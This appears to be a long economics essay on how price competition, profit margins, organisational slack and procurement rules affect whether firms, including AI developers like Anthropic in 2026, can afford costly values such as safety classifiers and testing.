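Each firm's margin shrinks when the price falls, but the average margin rises because the lower-cost producer takes most of the sales. Anyone who looked only at the average would conclude that competition had weakened.

The economist Jan Boone's indicator, also called the profit elasticity, is the percentage by which profit falls when a firm's costs are 1% higher. With two firms, it equals the logarithm of their profit ratio divided by the logarithm of their cost ratio. With many firms, researchers use company accounts or tax records to fit a line through the logarithms of profit and unit cost. In the example, the indicator triples, correctly showing that high costs have become more dangerous.

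In Dutch company data, van der Wiel and van Ours (2007) found that this indicator and the average margin usually agree, but that margins mislead in markets with few firms. Boone, van Ours and van der Wiel (2013), in *When is the price cost margin a safe way to measure changes in competition?*, also found that the more concentrated a market is, the more often margins show the wrong direction of change in competition. Few companies sell leading AI models, so margins could mislead there too.

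The indicator is useful for judging values because it converts a cost into lost profit. A rule that raises unit costs by 2% would lower profit by 6 or 7% in the first market and by 18% in the second. The indicator's main weakness is that it needs cost data from several firms that sell the same product. A firm with a better product may look inefficient because its costs are higher, and firms that make a loss have to be left out because the indicator uses the logarithm of profit. The indicator also doesn't measure a firm's resources. Under strong competition the $60 firm has more money than before, and could pay for a costly value for years if its owners wanted to.

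### How long profits last, and what the accounts hold

Ash's checks cost money every year, so one good year isn't enough to pay for them. Economists use many years of a firm's accounts to estimate the persistence of its profits, which is the fraction of its advantage over the normal return that survives into the next year. If Ash earns $2 million above the normal return this year and half of that advantage survives each year, it will earn an extra $1 million next year, $500,000 the year after, and $4 million in all. If nine-tenths survives, the total is $20 million.

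Dennis Mueller began this research in the 1970s with large American manufacturers. He found that high profits drift back towards the average, but that some firms keep part of their advantage. These estimates can overstate lasting market power, because an asset missing from the balance sheet raises the measured return year after year. Firms that failed or were acquired also drop out of the data.

A firm may still hold profits from earlier years. In 1981 the management researcher L. J. Bourgeois proposed estimating slack from published accounts, using items such as retained earnings, working capital, administrative expenses and debt. Researchers now commonly group such measures as follows. The figures for Ash assume $12 million in cash, $7 million of bills due within a year, and $25 million of selling and administrative expenses.

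| Kind of slack | Common measure | Ash |
|---|---|---|
| Unabsorbed | Cash and securities minus bills due within a year, over revenue | 5% |
| Absorbed | Selling and administrative expenses, over revenue | 25% |
| Potential | Debt over shareholders' capital (less debt leaves more room to borrow) | 0% |

After the price cut, the $5 million of unabsorbed slack would cover Ash's $1 million annual shortfall for five years, unless Ash has already promised the cash to someone. The 25% is much harder to interpret because most of it pays for people Ash cannot do without. Bourgeois recommended looking at changes instead of levels. If the figure was 22% three years ago and the business has not changed, the extra 3 points are a better estimate of the absorbed slack. The ratio still misses waste in production, such as the poor factory layouts Leibenstein described, because that waste is not recorded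 under administration.

### High margins without slack, and losses with it

Cedar, another invented firm, sells access to an AI model. It has annual revenue of $100 million and spends $30 million on running the model, so its gross margin is 70%. Its rivals bring out a better model every year and its customers switch easily, so Cedar spends $62 million on a successor. The remaining $8 million is the return its investors require. Cedar's economic profit is therefore zero, and it could pay for a $2 million safety test only by cutting the investors' return or spending less on the next model.

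A race tends to produce this result, because someone has a reason to spend more as long as the prize is worth more than the cost of competing for it. This may have partly happened in the American economy. *Rising Market Power Since the 1970s Has Not Resulted in Greater Profit* (2023), from the think tank ITIF, summarises work by Hasenzagl and Pérez, who studied markups, fixed costs and profits from 1970 to 2020 and found no rise in profit's share of the economy. De Loecker and colleagues disagree, because in their data the firms with the highest overheads also make the highest profits.

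To test for slack in Cedar's development budget, one would estimate how sales would change if Cedar alone cut the budget by a tenth. If customers would stay, part of the budget is absorbed slack. If they would leave, Cedar needs all of it, but only because its rivals are spending too. If every firm made the cut together, all of them could free up money.

Elm's finances are the opposite. It takes in $20 million a year, spends $70 million, and holds $400 million from investors. Its operating margin is −250%, yet it can keep operating for eight years. A value that costs $2 million a year, or 10% of its revenue, shortens that by about four months. Whether the $400 million counts as slack depends on its rivals. If one doubles its spending and Elm has to do the same, Elm will lose $120 million a year and run out of money in a little over three years.

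Elm may also get more money later. The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term "soft budget constraint" around 1980 to describe state-owned firms in socialist economies. The state covered these firms' losses with subsidies, tax relief or easy credit, and managers who expected a rescue had little reason to watch their costs. Elm's budget is hard if its investors would let it close when the $400 million runs out, and soft if they would put in more money even after bad results.

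Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin later showed that this can happen without any political favour. Suppose Elm has spent the $400 million and needs another $50 million, after which it would be worth $80 million. If the investors closed it today, they would get $10 million. They do better by paying the $50 million, which leaves them with $30 million, although they would never have agreed at the start to put $450 million into a firm worth $80 million. To detect this kind of slack, the estimator has to look at who the funders are, what they would lose if Elm closed, and whether they have rescued other firms, because no ratio in Elm's accounts can reveal it. The slack can also vanish quickly, because investors who lose confidence in an industry may stop funding all of its firms at once.

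### Who controls the slack

Slack protects a value only if the people who control the money want to spend it on that value. In large companies with many small shareholders, managers often have the most say over spending. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers with more cash than good projects tend to spend it on growth instead of paying it out to shareholders. Managers can use the same freedom to keep a costly principle until the board replaces them.

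Founders can keep control for longer if their shares carry extra votes. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder can outvote all the other shareholders with just over 9% of the shares. The firm's slack then depends on one person, who may change their mind or sell.

Shareholders who don't hold the value can sell to someone who will drop it. Before the price cut, Ash earns $10 million a year, which is worth $125 million to an investor who wants an 8% return. Without the checks, it would earn $12 million and be worth $150 million. A bidder who plans to cancel the checks can offer shareholders up to 20% more than their shares are worth with the checks in place. Ash could lose its rule through such a takeover while it still had plenty of slack.

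Lenders usually have no say until a firm breaks the terms of its loan. Suppose half of Ash's capital were a $50 million bank loan at 8%, and the loan required operating profit of at least twice the interest. The interest is $4 million, so Ash needs an operating profit of at least $8 million. After the price cut it makes $7 million. That easily covers the interest but breaks the condition, so the bank can demand its money back. Cancelling the checks would raise operating profit to $9 million, enough to meet the condition.

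## Profit margins, compute costs and slack at AI companies in 2026

Slack is easier to estimate for Anthropic than for any other AI developer. In October 2026 the company published a prospectus, the document a company must file in the United States before selling shares to the public, and it updated the figures twice in November. Earlier estimates of AI companies' finances relied mostly on leaks. The 2026 figures are unaudited but detailed enough for the measures applied to Ash.

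| Anthropic in 2026, $ billion | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.3 | 5.6 | nearly 10 |
| Operating profit | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Adjusted operating margin | about −12% | 19% | 15% |

The third-quarter results come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The compute figure for that quarter comes from *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a note by You for the research group Epoch AI. The first column is the half-year total minus the second quarter. For the half-year, Tully (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 10% in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*.

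Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but this has almost no effect on its slack. Nearly all of the loss is an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, because the notes became more valuable as the company did. Over the same six months, the business brought in $3.4 billion more cash than it spent.

### Which margin to use

The adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and the cost of matching employees' donations to charity. In the third quarter, including those two items turned an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion into an operating loss of $0.6 billion. Donation matching cost $2.0 billion, so share-based pay was roughly $1.1 billion.

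An estimate of slack should count share pay as a cost of keeping staff, but leave out donation matching. If Anthropic stopped paying people in shares, many would want cash instead or leave. Donation matching looks more like spending on a value, although it may also help with recruitment. On this basis, Anthropic made about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue.

Anthropic's economic profit depends on how much capital its investors have tied up in it. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Rolfes (2026), in the PitchBook analyst's note *Anthropic*, assumed that shareholders require a return of 12% a year. The required return on the $10 billion Anthropic had used up is $0.3 billion a quarter, which leaves an economic profit of $1.1 billion. On the full $141 billion, the required return is $4.2 billion, and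 economic profit is about −$2.8 billion before interest on the cash. Suppliers would probably not sign such large contracts with Anthropic if it had no reserves, so at least part of the cash should be counted as capital, and economic profit may well be close to zero.

The margin also depends on how well Anthropic forecasts demand. It signs most compute contracts years ahead, so when sales grow faster than expected, revenue rises while compute costs barely change. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, calculates that compute costs were twice revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026. By the third quarter, Anthropic needed more compute than it had reserved and spent $5.0 billion on short-term contracts. Anthropic did not publish the price difference, but if this compute cost 50% more than compute under long contracts, the extra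 cost would be $1.7 billion, or 10% of revenue.

### What the 85% margin covers

Press reports also mention a much higher margin, as in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The 85% appears to be the gross margin. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of revenue in the first half at $2.4 billion, which leaves 85% of revenue. That cost covers serving customers but not the compute for research and training. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that less than a third of the half-year's $8.9 billion compute bill went on serving Claude's customers.

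If all compute counts as a cost, the margin was 29% in the first quarter, 52% in the second and about 41% in the third. In June, Rolfes expected 44% for the second quarter, based only on leaked figures.

The 85% margin shows that Anthropic isn't losing money on each answer it sells, but it is a poor guide to slack, for the same reason as Cedar's 70%. Azhar (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that are at most six months old. A developer that stopped training new models could keep the 85% margin only until its customers moved to something better. Some of the research budget may still be absorbed slack, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

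### Cash and compute contracts

At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Its share offering in November raised about $81 billion more, though part of that may have gone to existing shareholders. Very few companies have ever had this much unabsorbed slack, by the usual measure. But Anthropic has promised to spend far more than this on compute.

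Press totals for these promises differ because they cover different contracts on different dates. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story on KSL, counts six suppliers and draws on a draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw in September. By late October, Tully counted $630 billion in cloud contracts and equipment leases. Anthropic also expects to pay $125–150 billion for capacity on Google's AI chips between 2028 and 2031, but Zinner notes that its table of commitments omits this estimate. Adding the estimate to Tully's total gives $755–780 billion, which probably explains most of the gap between $630 billion and the roughly $800 billion that Mowshowitz and Downing report. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) adds the same estimate to a smaller group of contracts worth $417 billion.

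Anthropic has since published its own total, which was $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November, including contracts it signed after September.

The total matters less for slack than the share Anthropic could escape if it needed the money for something else.

| Supplier | $ billion | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | 121.3 | Only after a serious breach by Google, and it must pay for any shortfall in use |
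| Amazon | 110.0 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon, and it must pay for any shortfall in use |
| Microsoft | 44.9 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft never delivers |
| Broadcom (equipment leases, September draft) | 161.2 | Only after a default |
| SpaceXAI | up to 120.5 | Yes, with 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google's chips, 2028–31 | 125–150 | The amount depends on delivery and use |

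The first three rows total $276.2 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) describes this as a firm minimum, although Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver. Tully estimates that 70% of his $630 billion figure, or $441 billion, cannot be cancelled. SpaceXAI can also end its agreement on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could lose that capacity to a company that builds rival models.

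According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion of the commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Anthropic's other cash costs, mainly wages, are roughly $18 billion a year. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, it would be about $21 billion short in the first year. If the $451.6 billion includes the first year's payments, compute payments would then average $117 billion a year through 2030, and the annual shortfall would be $67 billion. The September reserves would run out some time in 2029, and the share offering would add little more than a year.

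Anthropic's revenue is still growing fast, so this isn't a forecast, but it does show that most of the money in the bank already has a use. If growth stopped, a value costing 2% of revenue, or $1.4 billion a year, would shorten those three years by only about a month. The danger to the value would come from managers and investors cutting costs after growth stopped. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described planning for growth near the 10th percentile of what the company expects, which would leave room for a bad year.

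Some of Anthropic's potential slack would also disappear in a bad year. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, but it can defer part of that money if Anthropic misses revenue targets. A takeover like the one that threatened Ash's rule is less likely, because the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

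### What a safety overhead takes from the margin

These figures make it possible to compare the cost of screening conversations with an actual profit margin. Anthropic's first classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run Claude, and the newer ones add about 1%. The comparison assumes that half of the second quarter's $5.6 billion compute bill went on serving users. That share is probably too high, because in the half-year figures the whole cost of revenue equaled just 27% of the compute bill.

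| Compute for serving users, second quarter | 23.7% overhead, share of revenue | 1% overhead, share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the bill, $2.8 billion (assumed) | 5.7% | 0.24% |
| 27% of the bill, $1.5 billion | 3.1% | 0.13% |

Anthropic's adjusted margin that quarter was 19%. On the one-half assumption, the older design's overhead would take 30% of the profit, and the current design's a little over 1%. At the half-year margin of 10%, the older design's overhead would take more than half of the profit. Cost-cutters could therefore have targeted the older design in a weak year, but the current one costs too little for price competition to put much pressure on it.

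These are accounting costs, and the true cost depends on whether Anthropic has chips to spare. In the September draft it told investors that demand for advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute". If all its chips were in use and it could get no more, a 1% overhead would cost it about 1% of its sales, and a 23.7% overhead would cost 19%. In practice it can rent more chips at short notice or take some from research, so the loss is smaller, but each extra chip costs more than the average one. In a slump, running classifiers on idle chips would cost almost nothing, because Anthropic has to pay for most of its reserved chips anyway.

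For an AI company that is growing quickly, delaying a model is probably far more expensive than screening, so the values most at risk are those that take time to uphold. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters, or about 14% a month. If a month of extra testing held up a new model and delayed all growth by a month, revenue would be 12% lower until the company caught up, which would have meant a loss of $2.0 billion in the third quarter. This is close to an upper limit, because existing models produce some of the growth and a rushed model could drive customers away. But even a tenth of that loss would be several times the cost of the current classifiers.

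### Rivals with other sources of money

OpenAI looks more like Elm, the firm that lives on its investors' money. The Next Web (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI had third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, a margin of about −109%. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures aren't exactly comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud resellers at the full price the customer pays, but accounting differences couldn't close a gap this large.

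OpenAI has no profit to cover safety overhead, so its slack consists of its cash and whatever investors will still give it. At the third-quarter rate, it loses $44 billion a year. At the $852 billion valuation Rolfes listed in June, it could cover a year's loss by selling new shares worth about 5% of that valuation. Like Elm's, this slack lasts only while investors stay confident.

OpenAI's losses also affect Anthropic. A rival that can lose $10.9 billion in a quarter can charge less than its costs, or spend more on its next model than its sales would cover. Anthropic then has to give up some of its own margin to compete. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may explain the discounts and cheaper new versions that reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without those discounts and cheaper versions, revenue would have been 3.5% higher and, if sales volumes had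 stayed the same, adjusted profit would have been about $3.1 billion instead of $2.5 billion. A price cut of about the same size wiped out Ash's economic profit.

Google can fund AI with profits from its other businesses. Its parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. Google could therefore afford an expensive safety measure, but outsiders can't tell whether Gemini could pay for one itself, because Alphabet doesn't publish separate accounts for its Gemini models. Google is also a supplier and part-owner of Anthropic, so it profits when Anthropic does well, and the two have less reason than most rivals to ruin each other. But Google needs chips for its own models too, and Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers could put their own needs first.

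Much less is known about Chinese developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In early 2025 one of them, DeepSeek, reported that the chips serving its users cost $87,072 a day. If every user had paid the full price of its R1 model, it would have taken in $562,027 a day. That would also be a margin of 85%, and it also leaves out the cost of research and training. DeepSeek's actual revenue was much lower because it gave discounts and let many people use its models for free.

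When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can sell access to the same model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. The developer then has to fund its research another way. DeepSeek got its funding from High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, so its ability to keep a value that costs it money depends more on High-Flyer's willingness to keep funding it than on AI prices. Open-weight models also limit what Anthropic and OpenAI can charge. Rolfes argues that this limit is weak for now, because large customers also pay for support and for tools that fit into their own systems.

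### What falling prices do to slack

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The rate varies a lot between tasks. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

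Cheaper computing gives a seller more slack only if it can keep the saving despite competition. Suppose a developer has revenue of $100 million, spends $15 million on serving users and $66 million on everything else, and earns $19 million in profit. These proportions are close to Anthropic's in the second quarter. Suppose the cost of serving the same users then falls by a factor of 13.

| $ million | Before | Price stays the same | Price falls by the amount saved | Price also falls 13-fold |
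|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 | 86.2 | 7.7 |
| Serving users | 15 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Everything else | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| Profit | 19 | 32.8 | 19 | −59.5 |
| Cost of a 23.7% overhead, share of revenue | 3.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.6% |

If the price stays the same, the developer can afford almost any safeguard. If rivals force the price down by the amount saved, the developer's dollar profit is unchanged, and only the overhead becomes easier to bear. In the last column, the price falls 13-fold along with the cost of computing. The gross margin is still 85%, but the result is ruinous because the price has to cover research as well as serving, and the developer now needs 13 times as much business to pay for the same research. The overhead also takes the same share of revenue as before, so cheaper computing hasn't made the safeguard any more affordable.

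Sellers avoid the result in the last column by releasing better models, for which they can charge more, and by selling much more. This is expensive. You found that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, even as each unit of ability gets cheaper. So far, the leading developers have spent most of these savings competing to build the next model, so little remains as slack. A developer that kept its savings as profit would risk falling behind.

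These price cuts lower costs for firms that build products on other companies' models. Ash, for example, spends $20 million of its $100 million revenue on AI. If the price of AI halves, Ash saves $10 million a year, five times the net cost of its accountants' checks. But Birch can buy the same models at the same price. Once both firms have passed the saving on to their clients, Ash can afford its checks no more easily than before, and new bookkeeping firms need less money to start.

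Ash could keep a saving that Birch can't match if it gets better contract terms, which it might. Kahn reports that Anthropic charges customers less if they sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum spend. Signing one is risky at the current pace of price cuts, because the discounted price can soon be higher than the current ordinary price.

The supplier's safeguards have little effect on competition between Ash and Birch. As long as they buy from the same developer, both pay for its classifiers. Birch could switch to an open-weight model and run it without classifiers, but at a classifier overhead of 1%, a firm with Ash's AI bill would save at most 0.2% of revenue.

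## Measuring how much AI is bought under competitive procurement

Ash can lose business to a cheaper rival only if its clients are free to leave and would do so for a better offer. A seller's competitive exposure is the share of its business that a rival could win at the next purchase. Estimating it requires looking at how the seller's customers buy. Governments and large companies buy through procurement, the formal process of choosing suppliers and signing contracts.

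### Estimating exposure from contracts

An analyst can sort a seller's revenue into three groups. The first comes from contracts open on price, where the buyer sets a minimum standard and takes the cheapest seller that meets it. The second comes from contracts open on quality, where the buyer picks the seller it judges best, with price as one consideration. The third comes from purchases where the seller has no real rival, perhaps because nobody else makes the product or because moving years of records would cost too much.

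Each group's weight is the fraction of its spending that would go to a rival with a better offer. Exposure is the sum of each group's revenue share times its weight. The figures below are invented.

| Ash's clients | Share of revenue | Weight | Exposed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open on price | 40% | 0.9 | 36% |
| Open on quality | 35% | 0.4 | 14% |
| No real rival | 25% | 0.04 | 1% |
| Total | 100% | | 51% |

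The weights are the weakest part of the estimate. Ash could base them on its record of won and lost renewals, but an outsider would have to guess. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0, Ash's exposure falls to 31%.

The weights also depend on how much better the rival's offer is. By skipping the checks, a rival could undercut Ash by about $20 a year on a $1,000 subscription. If moving the books costs a client $150 in staff time, the client would need more than seven years to recover it, so few would leave for that saving alone. Many more would leave for a rival that charged half as much. The weights in the table might suit a discount of 10 or 20%, but whether competition threatens the checks depends on how many clients would leave over a discount of 2%.

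How much of Ash's revenue is open to competition each year also depends on contract length. Suppose the clients who buy on price renew every year, those who buy on quality every three years, and the rest every five. Rivals can then compete in any one year for 36% + 14%/3 + 1%/5 of Ash's revenue, or about 41%. Competing for the clients who buy on quality may even help Ash, if some of them want a firm that checks its filings.

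### What the published data cover

No published figure gives the share of AI spending that is open to competition on price or quality, but several sources cover parts of it.

The US government's contract database records how far agencies competed each contract and how many offers they received. In recent years agencies have recorded roughly two-thirds of their contract spending as competed. This label describes the procedure, so a contract can count as fully competed even when only one seller made an offer. The label also gives little information about which AI model won. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo to federal agencies, notes that agencies commonly get AI models through resellers or as part of larger software products. If three resellers compete to supply the same developer's model, the developer faces no competition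 for that contract.

Spending totals can also hide price competition. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of their chatbots for $1. Contracts like these add almost nothing to the totals, although the sellers were clearly competing for the business.

The European Court of Auditors calculated that the share of public tenders in the European Union with a single bidder rose from 23.5% in 2011 to 41.8% in 2021. This suggests that requiring a tender by law often doesn't produce an actual contest. But the figure covers everything from road repairs to office supplies, and a lone bidder may still keep its price down for fear that someone else will bid.

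Surveys of companies measure the AI market more directly. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, reported in mid-2025 that 11% of the businesses it surveyed had changed AI supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. In another survey that year, by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 37% of 100 large companies used five or more models. A company that already has accounts with several suppliers can move most of its spending from one to another without counting as having changed supplier, so the 11% probably understates exposure to competition. Both surveys are more than a year old and come from firms that invest in the industry.

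Exposure to competition is highest where software chooses the supplier. A router receives each request and passes it to one of many models, often the cheapest one likely to do the job, so sellers compete for every request. RouteLLM, a router published in 2024, sent easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to GPT-4. On one benchmark, it kept 95% of GPT-4's performance and cut costs by more than 85%.

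A router's rule determines how many requests a company loses by charging slightly more than its competitors. OpenRouter, which connects customers to many AI providers, has described a default rule for choosing between companies that host the same model. Leaving aside outages, each company's chance of getting a request is proportional to 1/price². With two hosts, one that charges 2% more than the other still gets 49% of requests, and one that charges twice as much gets 20%. If the router always chose the cheapest host, the more expensive one would get nothing in either case. OpenRouter publishes how much its customers use each model, but people who sign up for a router are unusually willing to change models, so they don't represent the whole market.

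### What price competition does to unwritten quality

A router or a purchasing department can compare AI systems only on what it measures. An AI contract can specify a price, a response time and a score on a test. It is much harder to specify what an agent should do when it notices a costly mistake that nobody asked it to look for.

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, modelled this problem for governments that must choose between running a service, such as a prison, and paying a contractor to run it. Whoever manages the service can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. Cutting costs saves *c(e)* but does harm worth *b(e)*, for example because cheaper guards are worse at preventing fights. Improvements are worth *β(i)*. Society's gain is

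c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i

Both sides can see the harm, but the contract is too vague to forbid it and the government could not prove it in court. The best level of cost-cutting is where one more dollar of effort saves a dollar more than the harm it causes, or c′(e) − b′(e) = 1. The contractor keeps the savings and bears none of the harm, so it cuts costs too far, until c′(e) = 1. It also puts too little effort into improvements, stopping at ½β′(i) = 1, because the government has to agree to pay for them and the two sides split the gain equally in the model.

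A government employee needs permission for both kinds of change and gets at most half of the net gain from either. The employee therefore takes the harm into account but puts too little effort into both. In the invented example below, effort e saves 6√e and does harm of e/2. The example assumes the employee is impossible to replace, which gives public staff the strongest incentives the model allows.

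| Cost-cutting only | Effort | Savings | Harm | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | 4.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Contractor | 9.0 | 18.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Government employee | 1.4 | 7.2 | 0.7 | 5.0 |

The contractor saves the most money and leaves society worst off. If the harm were only e/10, the contractor would produce a net gain of 8.1, compared with 6.3 for the employee. So the case against contracting out depends on how much harm the cost cuts do. In the model, contractors always cost less than employees, but the quality of their service can be higher or lower, because they also have at least as much reason as employees to improve it.

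Hart and colleagues also considered competition between contractors. A contractor has exactly the right incentives if customers buy for themselves, can judge quality, and can choose between perfectly competitive sellers at every level of quality, because any harm it does then lowers the price it can charge. A firm buying an AI coding assistant may meet most of these demanding conditions, because it can see whether the code works. But it is much less able to judge how well the developer tested the model for rare and dangerous behaviour, so a seller that cuts such tests may lose no sales.

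Buyers can protect a value by writing it into the contract. If a client's tender required an accountant to check every filing, Birch would have to hire accountants to bid, and the checks would no longer put Ash at a disadvantage in that tender.

### Cleaning in English hospitals

English hospitals have been able to outsource their cleaning since the 1980s, and they have to report infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists common antibiotics. *Outsourcing cleaning services increases MRSA incidence* (Toffolutti, Reeves and colleagues, 2017) uses these reports to compare 51 hospital trusts that outsourced cleaning with 75 that kept it in-house between 2010 and 2014. (A trust runs one or more hospitals.) The figures below are predictions for trusts matched on region, size and complexity.

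| | Outsourced | In-house |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning cost per bed per year | £2,894 | £3,130 |
| Cleaning staff per bed | 0.126 | 0.133 |
| MRSA bloodstream infections per 100,000 bed-days | 1.34 | 1.05 |

Contractors were 7.5% cheaper, employed about 5% fewer cleaners, and worked in hospitals with 28% more infections. For a trust with 1,000 occupied beds, that means a saving of £236,000 a year and roughly one extra bloodstream infection. Whether the saving is worth it depends on how many other infections poor cleaning causes, which the data don't cover.

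The comparison can't prove that outsourcing caused the infections. Too few trusts switched between in-house and outsourced cleaning to allow a before-and-after test. A statistical correction for how trusts chose between them gave a similar estimate, but it was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Two other results make a causal link more believable. Toffolutti and colleagues cite an experiment in which an extra cleaner worked on each of two matched wards in turn, and MRSA infections fell by 27% and rose again once the cleaner left. *Cheap and Dirty* (Elkomy, Cookson and Jones, 2019) followed trusts over time, controlled for lasting differences between them, and also found that contracted-out cleaning was cheaper, worse, and accompanied by more infections.

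Wards can get dirtier without anyone wanting it, because a tender judged on the price of cleaning and not on infections will favour a contractor with fewer cleaners, whatever its managers care about.

### When the buyer chooses on values

A large customer can also directly reward or punish a supplier for its AI's values. Suppose a chain of tax offices brings in 10% of Ash's revenue and demands that Ash skip the checks so that filings are faster. Serving clients costs Ash about 30% of what they pay, so losing the chain would cost it $7 million a year. That is more than three times the net cost of the checks, and more than twice what Ash lost in the 3% price cut. The chain can apply this pressure even if no rival offers a better price. The exposure estimate should therefore separately list any customer that could refuse to buy unless the value is dropped.

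The US government is such a customer, and it has begun to write rules about the values of the AI it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order against what it called "woke AI". Vought's memo, issued that December by the Office of Management and Budget, set out how agencies should carry it out. New contracts for large language models must require "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Sellers must provide their acceptable-use policy and information about how the model works, and an agency can end the contract if a seller refuses to correct a violation. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. It expires after two years unless the Office extends it.

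The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for many federal agencies, then drafted its own clause. The first draft went much further, according to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). It gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful" purpose and barred the system from refusing work because of the seller's discretionary policies. A developer that refused to support some legal uses would have had to drop that rule to accept the terms.

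After sellers objected, the GSA softened the clause. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June version limited the licence to the work described in the contract. The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It calls for "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective, and mostly drops the language about unbiased principles, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). The government may still test a model for bias, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend its use at any time.

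Part of the clause favours careful sellers, because a contractor must tell the government within seven days if a change to the model materially weakens its safety guardrails. But the clause also overrides any of the contractor's policies or terms of service that conflict with it, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

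In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The two sides later disagreed over how the military could use Claude. In February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any legal purpose, while Anthropic insisted that it not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

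At the end of February, Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. The designation restricts the military's use of Claude and bars defence contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) covers a hearing in May at which Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government can simply not buy a product it dislikes. Anthropic would then have lost one customer, whereas the designation also affects purchases by other companies, which may have had no objection to Anthropic's limits.

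The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. A federal court in California suspended one on 26 March, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026). In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other while it considered the case, as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026) reports.

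The final rulings also went in opposite directions. In August the California judge found that the government had engaged in "unlawful retaliation" (quoted in Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the majority reasoned that the department had enough grounds to see Claude's continued use in its systems as a national-security risk covered by the law.

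Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

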